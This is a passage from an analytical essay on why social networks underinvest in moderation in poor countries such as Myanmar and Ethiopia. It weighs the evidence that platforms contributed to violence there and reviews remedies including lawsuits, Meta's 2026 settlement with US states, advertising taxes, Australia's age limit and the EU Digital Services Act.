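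A company can open an existing social network in another country for little more than the cost of extra computing and a translated menu. But to moderate it, the company needs people who read each language and know the local politics, and software trained on examples in that language. A Spanish-speaking team can serve about twenty countries, but a Burmese-speaking team would serve mainly one, and Ethiopians speak more than 80 languages.

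Suppose a moderation team costs $3 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm, mostly to people outside the company. It also protects some revenue by keeping users and advertisers who would otherwise leave.

| | Small, poor market | Rich market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the team | $3 million | $3 million |
| Harm prevented | $20 million | $20 million |
| Revenue protected | $0.5 million | $5 million |
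| Company's gain or loss | −$2.5 million | +$2 million |

A company that considers only its own revenue and costs hires the team in the rich market but not in the poor one, although the team prevents the same harm in both. If the company had to pay for just over an eighth of the harm, it would hire the team in the poor market too. If that market needed four such teams for four languages, they would cost $12 million, which is still less than the harm, but the company would lose much more than it would with one team.

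The tenfold difference in revenue is realistic. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook reported revenue of $60.57 per user in the United States and Canada, $4.89 in Asia and the Pacific, and $3.43 in the group of regions that includes Africa. A team that kept 100,000 people from leaving would have protected about $6 million that quarter in North America and less than $500,000 in Asia and the Pacific. Myanmar's figure was probably lower than the regional average, which includes Japan and Australia.

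The example assumes that the harm is certain. If a country has only a one in ten chance of suffering it in a given year, the team prevents $2 million of harm on average, which is less than its $3 million cost. The chance has to be above 15 percent for the team to be worth paying for. Putting a full team in every country would therefore be wasteful, and ranking countries by risk would be sensible. In Myanmar, the warnings that began in 2012 were reason enough to rate the risk as high.

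In late 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protection around elections, The Verge reported from internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, for which staff in "war rooms" watched for trouble continuously. Most of the world was in the bottom tier, where staff would step in only if moderators alerted them, so countries with hardly any moderators got little help.

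The New York Times reported from the same leak that 87 percent of Facebook's budget for time spent on classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10 percent of daily users. Facebook replied that the figure was incomplete because it left out outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The figure is also old and covers only one kind of safety work. Even so, it seems unlikely that a budget based on the risk of violence would have been divided this way.

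None of this proves that anyone at Facebook weighed the wages of Burmese moderators against advertising revenue from Myanmar. Ignorance of the country may explain the company's failure to adapt its service as much as any such calculation. But Facebook made a profit of nearly $16 billion in 2017 and could easily have afforded to find out more. Low revenue from Myanmar helps to explain why nobody at the company treated learning about the country as urgent.

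### The companies' side

People in Myanmar wanted Facebook. Rio says they were hungry for news and entertainment after decades of censorship, and that getting their own access to Facebook was a major reason they rushed to buy smartphones. Keeping the service out until it was safe would have denied them something valuable, and in Ethiopia it would have removed one of the few ways to learn about the war.

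After 2018, Facebook hired more reviewers and a policy team for Myanmar, introduced software that detects rule-breaking posts in Burmese, and consulted local groups far more often. Rio credits Facebook for these improvements, but also found that the software made many mistakes and penalised people who had done nothing wrong.

Such mistakes matter most under a repressive government. Supporters of the army and Ma Ba Tha are widely believed to have reported their critics in large numbers to get them banned, so a system that removed every reported post would have helped the people it was meant to restrain. Governments can also press a company to delete criticism, and the police can arrest its local employees.

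These are good reasons to be careful about removing speech, but they don't justify having so few people who can read it. A moderator who knows Burmese can leave up posts about chickpeas and recognise an organised campaign against a critic. Rio also recommends targeting networks of fake accounts rather than individual posts, which requires fewer judgements about what people may say.

### Moderation since January 2025

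In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes". It would focus its automated systems on illegal and very serious violations and rely more on users to report the rest. Removals for hateful conduct and for violence and incitement then fell sharply worldwide, according to Human Rights Myanmar, a local organisation that spent the year from August 2025 to July 2026 testing how platforms dealt with hate speech.

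It collected 612 posts that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions: 301 on Telegram, 232 on Facebook and 79 on TikTok. Its first report covers the Facebook posts, more than half of which targeted the Rohingya. Explicit calls for imminent violence were extremely rare. Most posts mocked people's identity or blamed crimes on a whole group, and a system designed to detect only the most serious violations could easily miss them.

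The organisation watched each of the 232 Facebook posts for a month without acting, and 132 disappeared in that time. It then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook deleted three, rejected 89 reports and never answered the other eight. Appeals succeeded for about 13 of the rejected reports (15 percent). More than a third of the original posts were still online at the end.

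Most of the rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report, and most failed appeals ended after exactly 156 hours. Because of this regularity, Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook may close reports automatically when they reach a deadline, but it can't rule out an innocent explanation, such as handling them in batches.

The results don't show how common hate speech is in Myanmar, because the researchers found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips from local groups. They left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported immediately. When a post was deleted, they couldn't tell whether Facebook or the person who posted it had removed it. The 3 percent success rate applies only to posts that had already stayed up for a month, which probably included many that Facebook would consider borderline. The monitoring began after January 2025, so it can't show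 whether the new policy made things worse.

Meta could help settle that question, but it publishes its removal figures only for the whole world, not by country. Outsiders can see that it now removes much less hateful content overall, but not how much of the reduction was in places like Myanmar.

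## Did social networks make those crises worse?

People who blame Facebook for the violence in Myanmar may mean that someone used it to spread hatred, that its ranking showed hateful posts to more people, or that it led to more attacks. There is very good evidence that the army used Facebook to spread hatred. The evidence on ranking and attacks is weaker, partly because it is harder to get.

To show who used a network, investigators need the posts and some proof of who wrote them. To show that ranking spread the posts further, they need to know how many people saw each one and how many would have seen it in, say, a chronological feed. Only the company has those figures. To show that the network increased violence, researchers have to estimate how much there would have been without it, usually by comparing places whose access to it differed for reasons unrelated to violence. Killings that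 follow a wave of hateful posts aren't sufficient evidence, because the same hatred might have led to killings without the network.

### What the investigators found

In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told journalists that social media had played a "determining role" there, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*. The mission's report, published later that year, is more careful. It calls the role of social media "significant" and Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and describes the company's response as "slow and ineffective". But it says that the extent to which posts led to discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide country-specific figures on hate speech.

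A longer version of the report goes further, concluding that hate speech had "significantly contributed to increased tension" and to a climate in which people may be more receptive to calls for violence, as quoted in Lawfare's *Facebook’s Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*. The mission linked particular viral posts to particular incidents and called the connection between hate speech and real acts "more than circumstantial". It believed that posts had contributed to violence, but it didn't estimate how much, or how much less violence there would have been without Facebook.

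Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, objects that people now treat Facebook's causal role in the genocide as an established fact. The most influential source for this claim is the UN mission, which had asked for an investigation into whether Facebook played such a role.

The best evidence on the army's use of Facebook comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the UN Human Rights Council set up to prepare evidence for prosecutions. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 Facebook pages that the company removed in August 2018, and concludes that they formed a single network with clear ties to the army. Koumjian (2024), in *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign*, explains that some of the pages seemed to be about celebrities and popular culture. But they often shared administrators,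 used the same internet addresses as the army, and posted identical material within minutes of each other. One post drew more than 200 comments calling on people to shoot or kill Rohingya, or to drive them out of Myanmar for good.

This shows who ran the campaign but not what effect it had. The comments show that some readers wanted violence, though they may have wanted it before they saw the post.

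The army did most of the killing. The UN mission found that the soldiers acted under a single command and that the army had organised the civilians who joined in. Soldiers under orders don't need a Facebook post to tell them what to do, but the online campaign could still have made those civilians easier to recruit, or reduced opposition to the generals at home by persuading the public that the operation was justified. Schissler raises another possibility, in-group policing, which means pressuring members of the majority to support the violence. A post that calls a Buddhist a traitor for defending a neighbour might do this without mentioning the Rohingya, so a count of anti-Rohingya posts would miss it.

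New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* points out that Facebook didn't have to bring fringe views into the mainstream in Myanmar, because mainstream views were already deeply racist and the authorities often spread the misinformation themselves. This is a good reason not to blame Facebook for creating the prejudice, but a weaker defence against the charge that it helped the army exploit that prejudice.

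### Did ranking spread the hatred further?

Some of Facebook's own staff thought that ranking spread hateful posts in general. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* quotes the line "our recommendation systems grow the problem" from a 2016 company report. In August 2019 an employee wrote that "virality, recommendations, and optimizing for engagement" were a significant part of why hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook.

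These people could see data that outsiders can't, but they were not measuring what happened in Myanmar in 2017. Facebook adopted its "meaningful social interactions" measure in January 2018, about five months after the army's operation began, so that change can't have contributed to the attacks of 2017. It could have contributed to the spread of hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia, which began in 2020. But Facebook already ranked posts by engagement before 2018, and in Kalra's experiment in India, people saw fewer toxic posts about minorities when a random feed replaced the ranked one. Ranking therefore probably helped the army's posts to spread, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

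### Phone coverage and conflict in Myanmar

Most people in Myanmar who went online did so by phone, and mainly through Facebook, so Facebook reached places with phone coverage but not similar places without it. In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2021) used these differences in coverage to estimate the effect of social media on ethnic conflict, and found that Facebook reduced conflict on average but may have escalated it where ethnic tensions were particularly high.

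In a new version of the paper, Tähtinen (2024) no longer finds the average reduction, and finds no link between access to social media and more frequent or more intense conflict in Myanmar as a whole. For the Rohingya crisis, however, there is "suggestive evidence" that conflict was slightly more likely in places with Facebook.

Comparing places can easily miss the effects that matter most here. If posts read in Yangon made the public more willing to support an attack on Rakhine, villages in Rakhine would have suffered whether or not they had coverage. The national average also includes wars in Kachin and Shan States, which the UN mission attributed largely to demands for autonomy and disputes over land and natural resources. There is little reason to expect posts about Muslims to affect those wars. So Tähtinen's result is good evidence that Facebook did not set off fighting wherever it arrived,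 but much weaker evidence on whether the army's campaign helped make the genocide possible.

Another study of Myanmar, Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?*, examines what happened when people lost mobile internet access. The army seized power in 2021 and six weeks later ordered phone companies to block all mobile data. Fertig mapped phone signals across the country to see which townships lost the most access. Protests fell by about 25 percent, and by a further 8 to 9 percent for every additional 10,000 people who had been connected in a township. The shutdown had no such effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protests. By then, the army was arresting growing numbers of people for what they posted.

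Over a longer period, internet access was associated with more political violence and more military control, according to *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of the same project. This is weaker evidence than the shutdown, which was sudden and nationwide. Places with good coverage may differ from others in many ways. Some, such as towns on main roads, may matter more to both sides in a war. The finding also covers the whole internet and the conflict after the coup, so it can't show what effect Facebook had in 2017.

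### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Researchers have found clearer effects in countries with better data. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017, mostly damage to refugees' homes but also assaults and arson. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, an anti-immigration party. The AfD let anyone post on its page and, unlike the other parties, set no explicit rules of conduct. They also calculated the share of the population active on that page in each of 4,466 municipalities.

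In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks rose most in the municipalities with the most active users. When two towns differed by one standard deviation in activity, the rise in attacks between a quiet week and a busy one was larger in the more active town by about 35 percent of the average rate of attacks. The AfD's share of the vote didn't explain this. Müller and Schwarz got similar results when they measured local Facebook use by the number of people active on the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with fans of every political view.

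An event in the news could have caused both the posts and the attacks. To check, Müller and Schwarz looked at times when a nationwide Facebook outage or a local internet outage kept people off the site. The link between posts and attacks disappeared in both cases. It was also weaker in weeks when people had something else to talk about, such as the European football championship or the Brexit referendum.

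The results for local outages depend on very few attacks. The average municipality had about one incident every 150 weeks, and there were 313 cases of a municipality having a severe outage in a given week. If those municipalities were typical, they would have had only about two incidents in total during those weeks had the internet been working. Müller and Schwarz also drew 500 random sets of 313 cases, and the real outages gave a stronger result than 97 percent of them, so the result is probably not due to chance. The national failures affected far more people, but there were only eight of them.

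Müller and Schwarz argue that social media passes on hostility that has other causes. They do not claim that it creates attacks "out of thin air".

### Hate crime in Russia

The German results don't show whether Facebook caused more attacks in total or only affected which week they happened in. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) make this criticism in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, and their own study covers a much longer period.

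Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), Russia's main social network, in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Most early users were his fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore adopted VK earlier, and they still had more users years later. Bursztyn and colleagues controlled for the number of students each city had sent in earlier and later years, to account for cities' different ties to Saint Petersburg.

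They then looked at ethnic hate crimes from 2007 to 2015. In cities where the nationalist party Rodina had done best in the 2003 election, 10 percent more VK use led to 21.7 percent more hate crimes. In cities where Rodina had done worst, greater VK use had no effect.

The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already shared a hatred to find each other. That would also explain why the starting level matters so much. If 20 of a city's VK users are willing to take part in an attack, they can form 190 pairs, while 100 willing users can form 4,950, or 26 times as many. A network that helps these users meet will therefore do far more damage in a city that has 100 of them.

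VK may also have changed people's attitudes. In 2018 the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 people in a way that let them hide their individual views. Participants read a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with. For a random group, the list also included a statement about disliking some ethnicities. If the average answer is 2.0 without that statement and 2.4 with it, about 40 percent of people agree with it. By this measure, 10 percent more VK use raised the share who agreed by 9.5 percent, but it had no significant effect on what people admitted when asked directly. *Social Media and Xenophobia*, from FREE Policy Briefs, summarises an earlier analysis that found an effect only among young and less educated people, so the survey result is less secure than the one on hate crimes.

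The German and Russian findings concern hate crimes by individuals and small groups, so they are more relevant to events like the Mandalay riots of 2014, which began with a rumour on Facebook, than to an army driving out 700,000 people. They also give some reason to think that moderation can prevent violence. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study that found hate crimes fell after a German law made large networks remove hateful posts. In Ethiopia the evidence comes largely from individual cases such as the murder of Meareg Amare. The connection between posts and violence looks closer there than in Rakhine, because posts identified him and gave his address, but no court has yet ruled on it.

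### How an average can hide local harm

A social network can reduce violence on average and still increase it in the most dangerous places. Suppose a country has 90 calm districts and 10 tense ones. The network cuts violent incidents by 10 percent in the calm districts, perhaps because people protest instead of fighting, but raises them by 30 percent in the tense ones. Suppose also that an incident kills one person on average in a calm district and five in a tense one, where mobs are larger.

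| | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in calm districts | 900 | 810 |
| Incidents in tense districts | 200 | 260 |
| All incidents | 1,100 | 1,070 |
| Deaths | 1,900 | 2,110 |

A researcher who counted incidents across the whole country would correctly report that the network had reduced them, even though 210 more people had died. The effect in the tense districts would also be harder to detect because there are so few such districts. Tähtinen's first results had this pattern, with a lower average and possible local escalation. The later results have a milder version, with no overall effect and a possible small increase in the Rohingya crisis.

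### Protest and representation

Research using the same methods has also found benefits. In *Facebook Causes Protests*, Fergusson and Molina studied Facebook's effect on protests using the dates when it became available in different languages. Facebook opened worldwide in English in 2006 and added other languages gradually. When the French version appeared, for example, Facebook became more useful in French-speaking countries for reasons that had little to do with their politics. Fergusson and Molina estimate that without Facebook there would have been 14 to 26 percent fewer protests worldwide. They checked that countries with more protests had not been getting translations sooner.

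The protests don't seem to have changed governments much. Fergusson and Molina found no effect on regime change, democracy or the quality of government. In less democratic places, Facebook also helped to mobilise people against the opposition. But Facebook substantially reduced violent conflict within countries, especially those with a history of conflict.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that social networks are dangerous in any tense country. Fergusson and Molina suggest that protest gives people an outlet for anger that might otherwise turn violent, and that governments and armed groups hold back when more people can see what they do. Both explanations are plausible when a population is in dispute with its government, but they don't fit well when the army wants to expel a minority that much of the majority dislikes. The Rohingya could hardly have protected themselves by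 protesting, and the army kept driving them out despite international attention. Yet in 2021, people in Myanmar used Facebook to organise against that same army. The danger seems to depend less on how much conflict a country has than on who is hostile to whom and which side has the power to act on that hostility.

Local conditions affect the benefits too. Hatte, Loper and Taylor (2025), in *Connecting the Unconnected*, studied 8,814 parliamentary races in 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, where Free Basics reached different constituencies at different times. Free access to Facebook led to the election of more women, mostly first-time candidates from established parties, though only after one electoral cycle. People who used social media also had more egalitarian views about women in politics, apparently because they came across more varied and progressive content. The effect was larger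 where the press was less free, but it depended on fair elections, because voters' views have little influence when the government decides who wins.

Some of the conditions that made a network dangerous were visible in advance. The votes that distinguish Russia's most nationalist cities were cast three years before VK existed. In Myanmar, the 2012 violence in Rakhine came two years before SIM cards became cheap. Nobody could have predicted exactly what would happen from this evidence, but it was enough to show where a network needed more care. A company that offers the same product everywhere makes no use of such evidence.

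## Can law, taxes or competition bring the market closer to social needs?

Governments can make a company pay for the harm it causes, tax the harmful activity, or set rules for the product. They can also promote competition, so that unhappy users can switch to another service. Governments in the United States, Europe and Australia have tried versions of all four, but people in countries like Myanmar and Ethiopia have gained very little from them.

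### Making companies pay for harm

Liability works only if victims can realistically win in court. In the earlier example of a poor market, a $3 million moderation team would prevent $20 million of harm but protect only $0.5 million of revenue. The company would hire the team if it otherwise expected to pay more than $2.5 million in compensation. If victims had a one in five chance of winning full compensation, it would expect to pay $4 million and would hire the team. If their chance were one in twenty, it would expect to pay $1 million and would not.

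Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields social media companies in the United States from legal responsibility for what their users post, so they long faced little risk from lawsuits. Plaintiffs have recently tried to get around this protection by blaming design features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

Two juries accepted claims against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and enabling child exploitation. A judge later added $567 million to address the continuing harm, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

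A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Meta appealed in July and maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). Six million dollars is a small sum for Meta or Google, YouTube's owner, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won that much, the companies would owe $12 billion.

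A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, might have shown whether the first verdict was unusual, but every defendant settled before the jury could decide. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first, leaving only Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Snap settled on 2 November, a week after jury selection began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Other plaintiffs therefore still have only one jury's view of whether these designs injured a particular user.

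### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest case so far also ended in a settlement. A federal trial over several states' claims against Meta began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

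Reported totals for Meta's payments range from about $12 billion to $18 billion because they count different things. Meta must pay the states at least $12.2 billion over ten years. The total rises to $17.1 billion if competitors accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026). Texas made a separate deal for just over $1 billion, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds this to the $17.1 billion to get roughly $18 billion.

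For users aged 13 to 17, the main changes are these:

- They get two hours a day in total on Facebook and Instagram, not counting videos at least 22 minutes long.
- They can't use either app between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging.
- Meta sends them no notifications at night or during school hours.
- Meta hides the number of likes and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow.
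- Meta must respond to 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

Parents can relax some of these limits, including the two-hour time limit. Meta must also check users' ages and give an independent auditor access to its records. The time limit lasts five years, and most of the other duties last ten.

The guaranteed payment averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of the $201 billion in revenue that The Journal reports for Meta in 2025. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business. The time limit may matter more, because it directly reduces the attention Meta can sell.

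Meta agreed to pay an extra $4.9 billion if its competitors also limit teenagers' use. That is roughly the price of not being the only company with limits. The people who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment moved all of their time to other apps, so Meta has reason to fear that teenagers who reach its daily limit will spend their third hour on TikTok. Its chief legal officer told the Texas Tribune that the rules "will only work if all our peers join us" (Klibanoff, 2026). If they do join, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

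YouTube and TikTok may not find the offer attractive. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), Google and TikTok would each have to pay about $5.3 billion and change their products. They might still prefer this to being sued.

### Free speech, privacy and the science of addiction

Critics of the settlement object to both its methods and its evidence. The legal scholar Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, calls it "jawboning", meaning government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict itself. For example, the settlement covers content about gambling and "risky stunts", which the American constitution often protects. A federal appeals court had already blocked a California rule on like counts that resembled the one Meta accepted. Meta agreed to the terms,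 but it had warned that the litigation could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, and Kosseff argues that Meta can't give up its users' rights.

This argument is strong where the settlement deals with what people may see. It seems weaker for the ban on notifications at night, which applies whatever the notification is about.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) is more worried about age checks, because Meta can't identify teenagers without assessing adults too. Under the settlement, commercial age checks may mistake at most 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. It sets no limit on how often they may mistake adults for minors, though adults can appeal. Teenagers who want looser limits must link their account to that of a parent, who then sees the usernames of everyone who messages the teenager, so a gay teenager with hostile parents might reasonably prefer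 to keep the two-hour limit.

EFF would rather give people of all ages tools to limit their own use. The evidence on adults supports this, since most participants in the digital addiction experiment set limits when they had the chance. But such tools don't help someone who wants to use an app less only if their friends do too.

Other critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder, and heavy use does not prove illness. The average effects in experiments are also small, although some adults lose far more time than others to weak self-control. A jury could therefore be right about Kaley even if most users are fine. But jurors can't see how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram, and the dispute over teenagers' mental health is unresolved, so different juries may reach different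 conclusions from similar evidence.

Some people think the settlement does too little. New Mexico's attorney general complains that it leaves out child protections his state had already won at trial, according to Fortune (2026).

### Taxing harm, use or advertising

A lawsuit usually comes years after the harm, whereas a tax applies from the start. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others. A company that pays such a tax has the same reason to avoid the harm as if it were the victim.

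Suppose a social network can offer a calm feed or an angry one, and both cost the same to run. The angry feed is slightly better at keeping the audience that advertisers pay to reach, but each hour of use does 5 cents' worth of harm to other people. The table shows what the company earns under different taxes.

| Company's earnings per hour of use | Calm feed | Angry feed |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 cents | 12 cents |
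| Tax of 50 percent on advertising revenue | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Tax of 5 cents per hour of use | 5 cents | 7 cents |
| Tax equal to the harm | 10 cents | 7 cents |

Only the tax on harm makes the calm feed more profitable than the angry one. The other taxes take money from the company but leave the angry feed more profitable, because they charge the same rate whether or not an hour of use does harm. A tax on use also discourages people from sharing family photographs.

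Nobody knows how to measure the harm of an hour on a feed. Researchers still disagree about how much ranking spread hatred in Myanmar, so a tax office is unlikely to be able to assess the harm of billions of posts. A government that taxed posts according to their harm would also have to decide which speech was harmful, and such a tax would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

Actual proposals therefore focus on advertising, which is much easier to measure. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson suggested a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. Maryland passed the first American state tax on digital advertising in 2021, with rates of up to 10 percent.

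An advertising tax can still affect a feed if holding people's attention is expensive. In the example, a 50 percent tax cuts the angry feed's advantage from 2 cents to 1. If the angry feed also cost 1.5 cents more per hour to run, the company would choose it only without the tax. But a ranking formula costs about the same whichever posts it puts first, so this effect may be weak.

Romer hoped for a bigger change, in which companies would switch from advertising to subscriptions. A network funded by subscriptions would earn nothing extra from hours its users regretted, and would lose money if those regrets led them to cancel. But a fee would bring back the problem of unequal incomes. A student in California could easily pay $5 a month, while a Colombian at the poverty line would have to spend nearly 3 percent of their income.

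Poor countries would also get little money from an advertising tax, since advertisers spend so little there. Suppose Facebook had earned $5 a year from each of its 18 million users in Myanmar. A 3 percent tax would have brought in $2.7 million a year, less than the cost of the moderation team in the example, and the money would have gone to a government whose army was running the hate campaign.

### Age limits and the trap

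The experiment on product market traps suggests a reason for rules that apply to everyone at once. With the invented campus's numbers, a parent who takes away one child's phone moves that child from −10, on the network with everyone else, to −30, off it alone. The parent may sensibly give the phone back. A rule covering the whole class moves every child to 0, which no parent could do alone.

Real classes are less uniform. Only a third of the TikTok users in the experiment said they would prefer a world without it, so a ban would take away something the rest wanted to keep. A weaker rule could target only the features that make a network hard to stay away from. For instance, if a network couldn't use vanishing posts, people who logged in once a week would miss less. The settlement's pauses and night-time block partly do the same, since a teenager doesn't miss much on Instagram at 2 a.m. if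 other teenagers can't use it either.

Australia has gone further. Since 10 December 2025, it has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, even if a parent consents. A company that doesn't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 the Australian government said that social media companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so it can't be the number of children who left. Some children had several accounts, and some accounts may have been idle. A child can also watch many videos without logging in, or open a new account with a false age. The figure is good evidence that companies acted, but it provides little evidence of how much less time children spent on social media and none of whether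 they were happier.

The effect on well-being will be hard to measure because the rule began everywhere in Australia on the same day. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over 16, but these children are often friends. If the younger ones leave Snapchat, it becomes less useful to the older ones too. The comparison would therefore miss some of the effect of friends leaving, which is the effect that matters most if there is a trap.

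Age limits also don't cover adults, though the large deactivation experiments found tentative signs that some adults benefit from leaving social media. There are no comparable experiments on children, so lawmakers have acted first for the group with the weakest experimental evidence. They may be right to do so, since children are less able to look after themselves, but protecting adults shouldn't have to wait until the argument about children is settled.

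### Europe's duty to look for danger

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with the product as a whole. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these companies must:

1. Assess the serious risks that their design and ranking create, including risks to public security, elections, children and mental well-being.
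2. Take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, for example by changing the ranking or hiring moderators.
3. Pay for an independent audit.

They must also offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user, and report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. The reporting rule addresses the kind of moderator shortage Facebook had in Myanmar, but companies don't have to publish a figure for Burmese because it isn't an official EU language.

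The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Meta that would be about $12 billion, nearly as much as it must pay the American states over ten years. The European Commission has been much more cautious so far. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, charging X 120 million euros for the misleading design of its blue checkmark and for not being transparent enough about advertising and data. These violations are easier to prove than harm from ranking. The companies also write their own risk assessments, and have an obvious reason to find that the risks are under control.

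Article 36 of the Act covers emergencies. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can require the largest platforms to work out whether their services are contributing to it, take measures against it, and report back. The companies choose the measures, and the requirement lasts up to three months and can be extended once, by up to three more. Article 36 applies only to threats in the EU or a significant part of it, but a similar power could have been useful in Myanmar when the two matching rumours spread in September 2017.

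Other countries could pass similar laws, but a law that is reasonable in a country with independent courts may be dangerous in one without them. Demsetz's warning against comparing real markets with ideal governments is especially important here. In Myanmar, an emergency power over Facebook would have belonged to the government whose army was attacking the Rohingya, and that government might well have used it against people who reported the killings.

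### Would more competition help?

People often blame the faults of social networks on a lack of competition. The antitrust scholar Dina Srinivasan argued in 2019 that Facebook promised strong privacy while trying to win users from MySpace, then collected more and more data once its rivals had gone. Users pay no money, so a dominant company can't raise its price, but it can make the product worse by adding advertisements or taking more data. By this argument, a new competitor would force the company to treat users better.

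But competitors may also fight harder for attention. If only one company cleans up its feed, it can lose attention to other sites, so adding competitors may make it harder for each company to do this. In the Kleinberg model, where a user has two selves, a new network might win users with better posts or with posts that are harder to stop watching, and advertisers would pay for either.

Both arguments may be right about different features. Competition should improve features that users notice and can compare before they choose a product, such as the number of advertisements. It is less likely to improve features that they discover late or can't resist, and it gives companies no reason to reduce harm to people who never use the product.

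American competition law may be able to do little more. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly, largely because the company now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The judge noted that only 17 percent of time on Facebook and 7 percent of time on Instagram went to posts from friends. Much of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which any of the companies can supply. The problems with the feeds exist even though the companies already compete.

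A more promising reform would let people on different networks see each other's posts, just as people with different phone companies can call each other. A student who left Instagram could then still hear about parties, so being off it would be less bad than −30. This would weaken the trap without forbidding anything. But opening a network's posts to outsiders would also make it easier for rumours to spread, and the network would have to decide who should remove them.

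Competition could make safety harder to pay for in small countries. A network in Burmese needs a team of moderators who read Burmese. If three networks share the same users, each needs its own team, so the total cost rises from $3 million to $9 million while the revenue from those users may hardly change. The networks could share a team, but competitors would need a reason to cooperate. Strict rules, in turn, can weaken competition, because Meta can afford age checks and auditors more easily than a new company can. Calvert notes that some critics call the American settlement "regulatory capture via litigation" for this reason.

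### Countries that the remedies leave out

Most of this protection applies only within certain borders. The American settlement says that it sets no legal standard of care outside the places that signed it. A teenager in Ohio who reports a harmful post should usually get an answer within six hours, but when Human Rights Myanmar reported hateful posts, most of the rejections took four or five days. The reports may differ in difficulty, but Meta can evidently work faster when a court requires it.

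The settlement money also stays in the United States. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the state's share at $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, much of it earmarked to address harm to young Californians. Ethiopians who want compensation must first establish that a Kenyan court can hear their case, a question that has been in dispute for nearly four years. Even if they win, liability can only make a company pay for harm it helped to cause, so it can't make anyone build the rumour service that a tense country lacks.

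The main worldwide standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should look for ways its business might harm people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, check whether its measures work, and report on them publicly. It has this responsibility even where the local government ignores its own duties, and it should take special care in areas of conflict.

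Under the principles, a company that can't deal with every problem at once should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. By this rule, Myanmar would have been near the top of Facebook's list in 2015, although a budget based on advertising revenue would have put it near the bottom because its users brought in so little.

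Meta committed itself to the Guiding Principles in a 2021 policy, but no court or regulator enforces them. Under the principles, a company that has contributed to harm should help repair it. Amnesty International recounts that Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta to pay for a $1 million education project in their camp. Meta refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropic activities.

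## What happens when an optimising system's objective leaves out a need?

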